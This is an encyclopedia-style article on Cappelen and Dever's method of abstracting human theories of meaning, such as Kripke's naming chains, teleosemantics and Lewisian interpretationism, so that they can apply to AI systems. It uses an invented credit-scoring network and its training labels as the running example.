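# Anthropocentric abstraction: adapting human theories of meaning to non-human systems

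## Why a theory of meaning built on humans may not fit anything else

Anthropocentric abstraction is a method in the philosophy of language. It takes a theory of what gives human words and thoughts their meaning and restates it without the details peculiar to humans, so that other systems can satisfy it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever named the method in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a book about whether the outputs of AI systems mean anything. The underlying problem is older than AI. Philosophers built their theories of meaning by watching people talk and think, and people have mouths, parents, neighbours and an evolutionary past. These always come together in humans, so it is hard to tell from the human case whether meaning needs any of them.

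Cappelen and Dever's main example is a mortgage application. Lucie applies online, gives her bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts, and the bank rejects her within minutes. Her credit score is 550, which is very poor. The score came from SmartCredit, an AI system that Cappelen and Dever invented for the example, and no human assessed her. When Lucie asks what the 550 means, the bank readily answers that it represents how creditworthy she is. The bank has much more trouble when she asks what makes the number mean that.

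SmartCredit is a neural network, made of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It takes Lucie's data as a list of roughly 100,000 integers and outputs a number between 1 and 1,000. Nothing in the network's diagram visibly relates to credit. When Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means, the bank tells her that it means nothing by itself.

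The bank then appeals to the network's training history. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases, each with the score a human assessor had assigned, and the program repeatedly adjusted its connections until its outputs came close to those scores. With other training data, the same starting program might have learned to sort people by political affiliation or guess their favourite films. This explanation looks more promising than the wiring diagram because it at least involves credit, but the bank still hasn't explained why such a history should give a number a meaning.

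### Content and the questions one can ask about it

Lucie is asking about content, which is what a sentence, thought or output is about and how it represents that thing. Cappelen and Dever contrast the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with a sock. One can wear or mend a sock, but it isn't about anything and can't be true or false. The sentence is about a tower and a city, and it is true if the tower is in the city. Beliefs, hopes and fears also have content. So does a single name, which picks something out without being true or false.

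If the 550 has content, it represents how creditworthy Lucie is, and it is wrong if she is a safe borrower. This possibility of being wrong distinguishes content from mere evidence. Smoke is evidence of fire, but smoke from a stage machine isn't a false statement that something is burning. A bank could treat the 550 as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash, without supposing that it has content.

Lucie's two questions are at different levels, and Cappelen and Dever add another level above them. They use the name "Aristotle" to distinguish the three. It is a *semantic* fact that the name refers to Aristotle, and a *metasemantic* fact explains why it does. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, for instance, the name refers to Aristotle because present uses of it trace back through a chain of earlier uses to Aristotle himself. On an older account, a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions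 that speakers associate with it, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great". Supporters of the two accounts can agree about whom the name refers to and still disagree about why.

If Kripke is right that chains of use, not descriptions, settle what a name refers to, one can still ask why they do. Philosophers rarely ask this *meta-metasemantic* question explicitly. They can leave it unanswered for "Aristotle", because English speakers agree on whom the name refers to, whatever the explanation. There is less agreement about the 550. One person may say that the training history fixes its content, another that the bank's use of it does, and a third that only the network's internal computations could. Choosing among these answers requires a view of why one sort of fact should count rather than another. Cappelen and Dever would base that view on what people want attributions of content to explain.

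### Inside the system or outside it

Internalism, the view that content depends only on what goes on inside the speaker or system, looks right for some machines. Cappelen and Dever describe a few lines of code that print "5009 is a prime number" after checking every integer from 2 to 5008 and finding none that divides 5009 evenly. Having no such divisor is what makes a number prime, so the computation alone seems to explain why the output is about primes. Even this explanation assumes that a certain symbol in the code stands for division. SmartCredit's 150,000 connections provide no comparable explanation of its output, or none that anyone can follow.

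Externalism is the view that content depends partly on history, surroundings and community. Its best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. A person on Earth and her double on the other planet are alike on the inside, yet she has beliefs about water and her double has beliefs about XYZ. If that is right, what is inside a person can't fully determine what her beliefs are about, though it may still help determine it.

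Cappelen and Dever, who are externalists, also compare content to the value of money. Someone who examined a banknote's atoms, molecules and threads would never find out why it is valuable, because its value comes from what people do with banknotes. They think much research on interpreting AI systems makes the same mistake by looking for content at one level or another of the computation. The comparison illustrates their position but doesn't support it, because an internalist will deny that content resembles value in this respect.

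David Lewis (1983) takes a middle position in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. Pierre has heard of London under its French name, Londres, and believes that it is pretty. If the city he had heard of as Londres had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, but his psychology would have been the same. Lewis concludes that ordinary reports of belief mix psychology with facts about a person's situation, and that they rest on a narrower kind of belief, which is in the head and governs behaviour. One can accept this and still be an externalist about Lucie's question, because whether the number is about her actual creditworthiness is a matter of how it connects with something outside the network.

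### Theories made from human cases

Externalism in general is only the claim that facts outside the speaker help determine meaning. A usable theory has to specify which facts, and doing so brings in details about humans.

Kripke's account of names, from the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, begins with *anchoring*, the event that first ties an expression to a thing. Parents name a baby, or someone introduces a name by a description ("let us call the first person to buy this book Alfred"). The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each person who picks it up must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark doesn't have that intention, and so isn't talking about the emperor. Present-day speakers refer to the original bearer because they are at the end of such a chain. Kripke's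 example is a man who heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace. He knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he can't tell him apart from other famous physicists and has forgotten who mentioned him. He still refers to Feynman, and he would even if he were badly mistaken about him. No inspection of his brain would reveal whom he was talking about. The account also covers words for kinds, so "zebra" goes back to an occasion when somebody applied the word to those animals.

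Kripke's account is convincing about people, but it relies on things that people do. Cappelen and Dever note that SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or singled anything out by a description, and that it has no intention of using a term as its programmers use it. Taken literally, then, Kripke's account gives the 550 no content. This might show that the 550 really has none, or only that Kripke described how humans give terms content and other systems could do it differently.

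*Teleosemantics* is a family of views on which the content of a state depends on its function, which is what natural selection, training or design gave it to do. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed early versions, and Nicholas Shea a more recent one. Suppose a man sees a coloured band on the path and it looks to him like a snake. A teleosemanticist can say that his experience represents a snake, and not just a thin strip of red, black and yellow, because his visual system evolved in ancestors who survived by spotting dangerous snakes. The view also allows for error. If the thing on the path is a rope, the state still has the function of detecting snakes, but it has represented the rope wrongly. The biological form of the theory excludes SmartCredit, which did not evolve by natural selection. Whether training can take the place of evolution depends on what it means for a state to have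 a function.

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the contents that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Lewis presents the task as a problem about a man called Karl. Given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, the interpreter must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Certain principles constrain the solution, and the interpretation that satisfies them best overall is correct because it does so, with no further fact for it to match. If several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate where those interpretations disagree. The human element lies in the principles. Interpreters usually assume that a creature has beliefs and desires and acts on them for reasons, and Donald Davidson concluded that a creature too unlike us in these respects has no language. SmartCredit produces numbers when it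 receives data, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to interpret that as the conduct of a reasonable agent.

### Chauvinism and liberalism

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades earlier with mental states in general. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block (1978) used *chauvinism* for a theory's error of denying mental states to systems that have them, and *liberalism* for the error of attributing mental states to systems that lack them.

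His standard case of chauvinism is the narrow form of physicalism that identifies pain with a particular physical state, such as a brain state. On this view, a creature without a brain can't be in pain, however it behaves or is organised internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same seems to follow for beliefs and desires, though some philosophers have since argued that the identity theory is more inclusive. Behaviourism is too inclusive. It identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, so anything with the right outward behaviour counts as having a mind.

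Functionalism was supposed to avoid both faults. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, and they don't care what the state is made of. They drop the human material by a definite technique, which Block sets out. Start with a psychological theory T that mentions mental states, inputs (I) and outputs (O). Replace each word for a mental state with a variable, F, and leave the words for inputs and outputs alone. If F₁ is the variable that replaced "pain", the definition of pain reads:

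x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ) and x has F₁]

In other words, there are states that relate to each other, and to the inputs and outputs, as T requires, and x is in the one that plays the role of pain. Block applies this to a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Anything with two states connected in this way counts as being in pain when it is in the first. One could build such a thing from artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recorder, and it would presumably feel nothing.

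A functionalist will answer that the toy theory is too simple and that a serious one would exclude the gadget. Block therefore describes a system that satisfies a functionalist theory, however detailed. In his example, a table lists your output and next state for every state you can be in and every input you can receive. The government of China persuades a billion citizens to carry out this table for an hour. Each has a radio and one small task, which they perform only when satellites display a certain letter and a certain signal arrives. Together they control an artificial body. For that hour, the system is functionally equivalent to you. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt that it has a mind, and especially that it feels anything.

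Block answers the complaint that the system would run too slowly by saying that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. A more serious objection is that intuition is a poor guide here, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like a seat of feeling either. Block grants the point about appearances, but observes that each of us knows from our own case that brains can produce feeling, and that we have no such knowledge about nations with radios. Functionalists needn't accept his description of what is missing. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, holds that people who complain that functionalists omit the feeling of pain are usually just talking about pain and aspects of its functional role.

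A stricter theory could exclude the billion citizens, for example by requiring that a system share the detailed psychology that science finds in humans. But that requirement would also exclude any Martian who thinks and suffers with a different psychology. Block claims that any version of functionalism strict enough to avoid liberalism is chauvinist.

Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) describes a madman and a Martian who both feel pain. The madman is a human whose pain has the wrong causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian's pain has the same causes and effects as ours, but it consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. As Alter, Howell and Kind present it, the puzzle is how a physicalist theory can account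 for both. Defining pain by its physical make-up excludes the Martian, while defining it by its role in the individual excludes the madman.

Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if he is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. That population is humans for the madman, who is an exception among them, and Martians for the Martian. Ideally, the appropriate population is ours, since "pain" is our word; the individual belongs to it and is not exceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species. These criteria can conflict, and Lewis admitted that they won't settle every hard case. His solution also makes whether a man is in pain depend on other people. If everyone died except the madman and a few others built like him, his state might stop counting as pain, although nothing in him had changed.

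### From pain to content

These cases concern mental states in general, and applying them to content takes a further step. Block accepted that a functional duplicate of you who had grown up with XYZ instead of water might have no beliefs about water. He therefore restricted functionalism to states that don't depend on such connections to the outside world, which excludes much of content. His doubts are also strongest about feeling, and Lucie doesn't need to suppose that SmartCredit feels anything.

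Lewis takes this step explicitly. He argues that Karl might believe himself a fool because the best interpretation of Karl's kind assigns him that belief, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not. His less controversial example is a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. If one 58C is defective from the factory, so that the state does not play its usual role, nothing about that machine alone gives us reason to read the state as that number. Lewis thinks, plausibly, that we should still read it that way because the machine is a 58C.

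The calculator example shows that a theory of content need not require a biological body, speech or evolution. But Lewis's theory does require a kind with normal members, and SmartCredit has no obvious kind. It might belong with other credit-scoring programs, or with every network that began from the same code, including the one that ended up guessing favourite films. Lewis allows that when the kind is unclear, the content may be indeterminate too.

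Another difficulty is that a theory is, by definition, chauvinist only if it excludes systems that *in fact* have the state, so nobody can show that Kripke's account is chauvinist towards SmartCredit without first deciding that the 550 has content. Someone who thinks that meaning requires a speaker with intentions will say that the account is right to exclude SmartCredit. Block could appeal to a fairly common reaction to his billion citizens, and Lewis to the ordinary treatment of calculators. People's habits are mixed when it comes to the 550. Banks treat it as telling them something, but many of the same people would say, if pressed, that this is only a manner of speaking.

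A theorist who wants to include SmartCredit has to loosen the human accounts, but it's unclear how far they can be loosened before nothing is left. The theorist could remove babies and marketplaces from Kripke's theory, then pointing, and then perhaps even the intention to use a word as others do. Eventually only the claim that content comes from some relation or other to the environment would remain, which Cappelen and Dever reject as too vacuous to be useful. Wet pavement, for example, is related to the rain but isn't a statement that it rained.

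## How anthropocentric abstraction works

Loosening Kripke's theory until a credit-scoring program satisfies it would be arbitrary without an independent reason to think the theory is too strict. Cappelen and Dever find one in the tension between the claim that philosophers based their theories of content only on humans and the claim that beings with a very different make-up could plausibly have content too. If a theory based on human cases were right in every detail about content wherever it occurs, a being with no parents, no fingers to point with and no fellow speakers would have no content, whatever else it could do. It is hard to see how philosophers could have discovered this by examining only humans. More probably, the theory includes details that are true of humans but don't explain why anything has content.

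Someone who has only ever seen pendulum clocks might define a clock as a device with a swinging, weighted rod and gears that count the swings and turn two hands. This is true of every clock she has seen, but not of a quartz watch with a vibrating crystal and a row of digits. When she comes across one, she would do better to revise her definition than to deny that the watch is a clock. She might now say that a clock has one part that repeats some motion at a steady rate and another that counts and displays the repetitions. Defining a clock as anything that changes with time would be too broad, because it would include a rusting gate.

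The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because everyone can see that the watch tells the time, whereas people disagree about whether SmartCredit's 550 means anything. But the argument requires only that *some* very different being, such as one of Block's Martians, could have content. Someone who is sure that the 550 is meaningless can accept this and agree that a general theory should leave out the human details in Kripke's theory. So the argument gives a reason to abstract, but it doesn't show that SmartCredit will satisfy the more abstract theory.

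Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that the content of human language could also have been fixed differently. English speakers judge that a name stands for the person at the start of the chain of uses, and they let experts correct them about what their own words apply to. If they instead ignored where a name came from and cared only about the descriptions they associated with it, the usual arguments for externalism would fail and an internalist theory would fit their language. Treating Kripke's account as a definition of content therefore denies content to some possible humans as well as to machines. It doesn't follow that all the ways of fixing content have something useful in common, and Cappelen and Dever came to doubt that they must.

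### The recipe

The method starts from a pattern in human language, such as the naming of a baby. The theorist describes the pattern in full human detail, then removes details step by step to produce a series of increasingly general descriptions. She then chooses one that is general enough for non-human systems to satisfy, but not so general that it applies to almost anything and loses too much of what made the original pattern important. Cappelen and Dever call this level the *abstractive sweet spot*.

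Often the theorist has to replace a detail, because deleting it would leave the theory incomplete. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever give two tentative examples. Paul Grice held that the meaning of an utterance depends on what the speaker intends to communicate. If an AI system has no intentions, one might appeal to those of its programmers. Davidson's theory assigns whatever contents make the best rational sense of how a speaker gets from perception to action. For a system that neither perceives nor acts, one might substitute data input for perception and data output for action.

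A theorist who stopped there would have one theory for people and another for machines, but the aim is a single theory that covers both. In Davidson's case, it might concern how a system gets from the information it receives to what it produces. Unless the theory requires this process to be rational, it also applies to a thermostat, which gets from an input to an output too. But a theorist who keeps that requirement has to explain what would make SmartCredit's calculation rational rather than merely reliable.

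### A ladder for anchoring

The ladder below uses anchoring to illustrate how the descriptions vary in specificity, starting with the most specific. Other wordings or more rungs would work as well.

1. A speaker points at something in front of her and gives it a name aloud.
2. A speaker singles something out, by pointing or by a description, and gives it a name.
3. Someone, who need not ever use the expression, deliberately assigns it to a thing or property.
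4. Some process, deliberate or not, ties an expression to a thing or property, so that later uses depend on the tie and can be mistaken.
5. An expression tends to occur when a certain thing or property is present.
6. An expression stands in some relation to the environment.

The requirement of pointing is too narrow even for humans. Kripke's example is Neptune, which an astronomer named before anyone had observed it, as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. He couldn't point to it, so his baptism (the philosophers' term for a first naming) relied on a description. A theorist can therefore drop the pointing requirement based on human cases alone, without considering machines.

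The requirement that the namer also use the expression is harder to judge. Parents name babies who can't yet speak, so the bearer of a name need not take part in the naming. But parents go on to use the name themselves, and it isn't obvious that an outsider could give content to expressions that only others produce. If an outsider can, SmartCredit's programmers might have made its outputs refer to creditworthiness through their own intentions, without the network needing any.

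Even a human name may not need to be deliberately assigned. Gareth Evans, a critic of Kripke's account, pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied the name to the island, apparently meaning to use it as others did. It now refers to the island, although nobody set out to give the island a new name. A defender of deliberate baptism could reply that later mapmakers and sailors supplied the missing intention when they pointed at the island and called it Madagascar. They did use the name intentionally, but they thought it was already the island's name. So it seems that a tie between a name and a thing can form, or move, through use that nobody planned, which makes it less odd to ask whether a process such as training could create one.

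As descriptions of anchoring become more abstract, they begin to leave out the possibility of error. Suppose a child says "fox" when she sees a fox, and also when she sees a small dog at dusk. If her word stands for whatever is usually there when she says it, it stands for foxes or small dogs at dusk, and she has never made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the word ends up standing for one thing *or* another. A description of anchoring that mentions only what tends to be present can't explain why "fox" is a mistake when she says it of the dogs but not of the foxes.

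The last description on the list applies even to wet pavement, which has no content. It also doesn't determine the content of things that have one. The name "Napoleon" is related to an emperor, but also to Corsica and to the printers of history books. Likewise, Lucie's 550 is related to her income, to the electricity supply of the data centre and to every case in the training data. A theory that cites only "some relation to the environment" leaves open which of these the number is about.

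The right level of abstraction is probably near the description of a process that ties an expression to something and allows for later mistakes. That description isn't yet a theory, since terms such as "tie" are vague and a theorist would still have to say what makes a use mistaken. For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever look for this process in training, and they use a principle about maximizing knowledge to guide which contents to assign.

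Kripke's account must also explain how an expression keeps its content, and abstraction is more controversial here. One could remove the speaker's *deferential intention*, her intention to use the name as others do, and require only that later uses depend on earlier ones in some suitable way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against this. Some philosophers use externalism to defend the meaningfulness of AI outputs, arguing that a system can refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature. The paper replies that a speaker can lack such knowledge and still need an intention to refer. Kripke himself requires anyone who borrows a name to have a deferential intention.

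This describes Kripke's view accurately, and it shows that his externalism never placed everything relevant outside the speaker. Whether the intention is essential is a separate question. In his theory, it distinguishes people who use "Napoleon" for the emperor from the owner who uses it for an aardvark. A theory without the intention needs another way to draw that distinction. If only an intention can draw it, then the intention isn't just a human peculiarity, and a system without intentions can't inherit content along a chain of uses.

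### Bottom-up and top-down

A theorist can develop a general account of content from the bottom up, by generalising from what agreed cases of content have in common, or from the top down, by starting with a general condition on content and asking which systems meet it. One such condition might be that anything with content must be capable of error. Cappelen and Dever work mainly from the bottom up, and they take Kripke as a model.

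Kripke's procedure is bottom-up because he starts from what people would say about particular uses of names. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the older, descriptive theory, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt without knowing it. Kripke thinks this is clearly wrong, and that they would be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. He sets this case beside others, such as the man who has barely heard of Feynman, and asks what could link each speaker to the right person. His answer is the chain of uses, which he does not derive from a general theory of content.

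One advantage of starting from human cases is that philosophers agree more about cases than about general theories. A top-down theorist needs at least a provisional view on the meta-metasemantic question before she can begin, and she will probably still use human cases to test her general condition.

The bottom-up method has a matching weakness, because it needs agreed cases to generalise from and all the undisputed ones are human. Cappelen and Dever add AI outputs on the premise that these seem to have content too, but a sceptic about AI content won't grant that. The human cases alone also can't settle which of their shared features matter. Everyone in Kripke's examples has both intentions and a body, but his theory includes only the intentions. That seems sensible, but to choose between them he must already have had some idea of what would help to explain reference.

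*Making AI Intelligible* also uses "top-down" in an unrelated sense, for David Papineau's form of teleosemantics, which assigns contents to whole beliefs before the concepts that make them up. For example, one would first work out that a certain belief is the belief that it is raining, perhaps from how it guides the use of umbrellas. The concept of rain would then get its content from what it contributes to that belief and to others, such as the belief that rain ruins hay. This order concerns the parts of a single creature's thoughts, not how a theorist gets from humans to other systems, so someone could accept it and still reach a theory of AI content by generalising from human cases.

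### How people and AI systems differ

To know which human details are likely to cause trouble, a theorist needs to know how AI systems differ from people. Two of the differences Cappelen and Dever give in their book are the AI systems' limited range and single purpose. People talk about credit, foxes and dead emperors to warn, joke or pass the time, while SmartCredit only scores loan applicants. A theory that identifies content from how a speaker's many beliefs and remarks fit together will be hard to apply to SmartCredit, which provides very little such material. But its single purpose makes it easier to guess what its outputs are about.

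AI systems may also differ from humans in their mental states and capacities. In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever suggest that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and have beliefs only by analogy. They also raise the possibility that these systems have no intentions, perception or capacity for action. This would matter because Grice's theory depends on intentions, and Davidson's on perception and action. Lewis held that a language belongs to a community because its members follow a convention of truthfulness and trust, trying to say what is true and expecting others to do the same. AI systems may also be unable to take part in such a convention.

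People also make AI systems as tools for satisfying human desires. A Martian would presumably have its own purposes, but a theorist can look to the bank or the programmers for the purposes SmartCredit lacks. Cappelen and Dever therefore regard AI systems as partly alien and partly familiar, and think something like ordinary interpretation may be possible once we consider how the systems relate to humans.

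AI systems also lack a clear boundary, which is a problem for both externalists and internalists because they need to distinguish the inside of a system from the outside. It is unclear what the equivalent of Putnam's two inwardly identical people would be for a neural network. Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies of the same network are alike inside if they run on computers of different power, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is part of the system or its surroundings. Similar questions arise about people who rely on notebooks, although a person's skin at least provides a clear physical boundary.

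Today's general-purpose models are much less limited in range and purpose than the classifiers of 2021. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) begins from the success of large language models across many domains of AI research. A single model can assess a loan application, write about Napoleon and explain why 5009 is prime. Many models also accept images and operate other software, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI systems lack anything resembling perception or action. Whether they have anything resembling intentions is much more contentious. Millière and Buckner describe a debate in which some people attribute the models' performance to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, and others to shallow pattern matching.

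General-purpose models may need less abstraction in some respects, because they produce sentences, which give a theorist names and predicates to work with. But unlike SmartCredit, they have no single purpose that indicates what all their outputs are about. The English form of an output doesn't settle its meaning either. Cappelen and Dever insist that even if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes an argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

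These comparisons can only partly guide the abstraction. If the theorist removed every feature that AI systems lack, AI systems would automatically satisfy the remaining theory, so satisfying it would be no evidence of content. She needs a separate reason to think that each feature she removes is inessential. There is a very good reason to think this about pointing, because human names can work without it. The reasons are weaker for intentions, and a theory that removes them should replace them with something that serves the same function.

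### Different mechanisms for different expressions

The method is compatible with *pluralism* about metasemantics, the view that different mechanisms can fix the contents of different expressions, and Cappelen and Dever are pluralists. Even names can get their contents in two ways, by pointing and by description. The word "and" is a clearer case, because nobody could have introduced it by pointing at anything. A common suggestion is that it gets its content from its role in reasoning. We can infer either half of "it is cold and it is wet" from the whole, and the whole from the two halves together.

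Cappelen and Dever distinguish several ways in which mechanisms might vary. They might differ between types of word, so that names work in one way and moral vocabulary in another. They might also differ with a word's place in a sentence. "Mark Twain" could depend on one mechanism in "Mark Twain wrote novels" and on another in "Ann believes that Mark Twain wrote novels". Mechanisms might differ between languages, such as English and the programming language C++, or between speakers of one language. For some speakers, their intentions might determine what "that" refers to, while for others it might be whatever best fits the conversation so far. In principle, any combination of these variations is possible.

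This variety could also be described as a single theory with several clauses, one saying that a name's causal history fixes its content and another that the content of a connective such as "and" is fixed by its role in inference. Cappelen and Dever doubt that much more than terminology is at stake. But one could keep adding clauses to such a theory until it explained everything, including things that have nothing to do with content. Whether to combine the clauses depends on whether doing so would hide useful generalisations about each kind of expression, and for names and connectives it probably would.

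Pluralism makes the method more manageable, since a theorist can abstract from one human mechanism at a time. But she has to decide what kind of expression she is dealing with before choosing which mechanism to start from. The 550 might resemble a predicate, as if the system had called Lucie a bad risk, or it might be more like a thermometer reading. The theorist also has to explain why the 550 concerns Lucie rather than some other applicant, and why it concerns her creditworthiness rather than, say, her income. The two explanations may involve different mechanisms.

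Cappelen and Dever take the same attitude to animals, pictures, dance, music and film. They think each needs its own investigation, and they don't expect a theory of AI outputs to cover them all. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards. No monkey introduced it in a naming ceremony, and an explanation of its content would presumably involve evolution and learning. A painting can show the exact curve of a shoulder, which words can capture only in part, and it doesn't divide neatly into names and predicates. Film may combine two mechanisms in one image. A shot of an actor in a crown shows the actor because light from him reached the camera, but it shows a king because of the story the film-makers are telling.

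Dividing the subject in this way is reasonable, because a theory of names shouldn't be expected to explain a waltz. But it also removes a possible check on the theory of AI content. If that theory fails for a painting or a monkey's alarm call, its defenders can reply that it was never meant to cover them. They can't say this if it fails for human names, because they abstracted the theory from those cases.

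## The method applied to one credit-scoring system

To apply their method to SmartCredit, Cappelen and Dever consider the output "Lucie is high risk", which is easier to analyse than a bare number. The predicate "high risk" stands for a property, and the name "Lucie" stands for a person. The sentence also attributes the property to the person, which a list of the two expressions wouldn't do. As pluralists, Cappelen and Dever explain each of these with a different theory. They adapt Kripke's account for the predicate, a theory of mental files for the name, and a theory of predication as an act for the attribution.

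### The predicate

If people had introduced "gold" in a baptism of the sort Kripke describes, they might have pointed at some lumps and announced that gold was whatever substance nearly all of them consisted of. Soames (2004), in *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds*, gives a more detailed example. People gather some typical tigers, and perhaps some animals they take not to be tigers. "Tiger" then stands for the species that includes all or nearly all of the tiger samples and none, or nearly none, of the others. The predicate "is a tiger" applies to every member of that species, including tigers nobody has ever met. Soames thinks it is enough, without any ceremony, that people began calling certain animals tigers and intended the word to cover everything of the same kind.

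SmartCredit has neither a ceremony nor an intention to rely on, so Cappelen and Dever replace both with training, in what they call AI anchoring. Old applications that people have labelled take the place of the samples. A common way to fit the network to the labels is to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the data about one past applicant, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for that applicant, and yᵢ is the label, say 1 for high risk and 0 for everyone else. After training, the connections stay fixed and the network scores people who weren't in the training data. Its output for Lucie therefore depends on how somebody labelled other people, perhaps years before.

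This is a lot like Soames's baptism, with positive and negative samples and a result that extends beyond them. But in the human case, the speakers' intention also helped determine what the word applies to. Every tiger in the sample is also a mammal and an animal, and the intention to name a *species* rules out those broader groups. The intention also explains how a sample can be wrong. If someone had put a leopard among the tigers by mistake, "tiger" wouldn't have come to cover leopards. The sum above contains no such standard, because it includes each applicant's label but not whether the applicant really was high risk.

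"High risk" is also less like "gold" than "tiger" is. Kripke's own candidates were a mixed group. *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* lists them as ranging from "water" and "tiger" to adjectives such as "hot" and "loud". Still, scientists could investigate samples of gold and find out what they had in common. High-risk borrowers have no such shared constitution. One has lost his job, another gambles, and another has guaranteed her cousin's debts. deRosset (2011), in *Names and Natural Kind Terms*, remarks that fixing reference by samples can go wrong when the samples are very different from one another. The borrowers are all unlikely to repay, but this similarity stands out only to someone who is thinking about lending. Someone involved in the training therefore probably has to have lending in mind already.

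### Wrong labels and invented applicants

Cappelen and Dever imagine that Pat labels thousands of training cases and wrongly marks three applicants, A, B and C, as high risk. The training might anchor SmartCredit's output to the property Pat had in mind, being high risk, or to the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. In the second case, SmartCredit makes no mistake when it marks A as high risk, because A has the property that the output stands for.

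Let H be the set of people who really are high risk, and let D be H with A, B and C added. D matches every label in Pat's cases, while H matches all but three. A theorist who says that training anchors an output to whatever best fits the labels must therefore choose D.

But fit with the labels is a poor criterion, because far too many sets fit perfectly. The labels don't determine how to classify anyone outside the training data. Even if there are only a thousand such people, each can independently be in or out of a set, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, or more than 10³⁰⁰, agree with every label Pat assigned. D is one of these sets, and most of the others are much stranger.

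Correct labels don't remove the problem. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) describes a person in a foreign country who hears the local word for "fire truck" whenever she sees a picture of one. Every picture of a fire truck also has a small horizontal blue line, and the other pictures don't. The word could mean "fire truck" or "blue line", since both meanings fit everything she has seen. She would probably guess correctly because she knows what people tend to have words for, but a network that scores loan applicants lacks this knowledge.

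The most natural solution is to appeal to what Pat meant. She was trying to mark high-risk applicants, and she would change A's label if someone showed her his repayment record. This solution also works if she was dishonest. If she marked A as high risk because she dislikes him, she wants the bank to believe something false about him, and her plan depends on "high risk" keeping its usual meaning.

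However, Pat doesn't produce the output, and SmartCredit has no deferential intention to connect it to her. Many people with different ideas of what they were marking may also have contributed labels. Some might count a single missed payment as high risk, while others might count only outright default.

One could instead look at how the trained network behaves. Three bad labels among thousands may make little difference, so the network may give A a good score despite his label. Its behaviour then fits H better than D. But large networks can also memorise individual cases, and a network that had memorised A's case would mark him as high risk whenever it received his data. If behaviour determined the content in both situations, the output would always stand for whatever the network tends to mark, and the network could never be wrong. The child who says "fox" of small dogs at dusk presented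 the same difficulty.

Three mistakes are an easy case, because "nearly all" in Soames's formula allows for a few bad samples. Suppose instead that the assessors distrusted freelancers and marked them all as high risk. Of the 10,000 applicants with that label, 2,000 are freelancers who repaid all their loans. Then only 80 per cent of the positive samples are high risk, but all of them are either high risk or freelance. If the samples alone fix the content, the output probably means "high risk or freelance", and so the output is true of a freelancer who has never missed a payment. She would presumably say it was false. A theorist who agrees with her has to appeal to something besides the samples, and the best candidate is what the assessors were trying to do.

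So training preserves part of what made the human baptism work. It connects later outputs to earlier samples and extends to new cases, but it doesn't supply the standard by which a sample can be wrong. Cappelen and Dever can get that standard from the people who labelled the samples, which suits their view that AI systems are only partly alien. The theory then still relies on an intention, but it is the labellers' intention rather than the speaker's. For a Martian whom nobody had trained, the theory would need another source for the standard.

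Correction might also help determine what SmartCredit's outputs are about, as Cappelen and Dever think it does for people's words when they defer to experts. SmartCredit can't defer to anyone, but the bank can add A's good repayment record to the data and retrain the network. If the bank keeps doing this, it becomes more plausible that the outputs are about real risk, because borrowers' actual behavior now affects the outputs. It's less plausible if the training stopped with Pat's labels and nobody ever checked them.

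Cappelen and Dever also consider invented training cases. Programmers who have records of too few defaulters might make some up, giving each a believable income, some debts and a label. An invented applicant has never borrowed anything, so it isn't an instance of the property. A few such cases among thousands do no more harm than Pat's mistakes. But if every case is invented, the network has had no contact with a high-risk person, and a theory based on contact with samples seems to give the network's output no content.

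This seems too strict when compared with human language. A child can learn the word "zebra" from a picture book, and the drawings connect her with zebras because the artist, or someone the artist learned from, had seen some. Real borrowers may likewise have influenced the programmers' ideas about what a defaulter's finances look like. If the programmers knew nothing about lending and guessed, the invented cases might still work as a description, like the one an astronomer used to name Neptune before anyone had seen it. "High risk" would then stand for the property that people matching the invented cases would have. But somebody has to intend the cases as a description of that property, so this solution also depends on the programmers.

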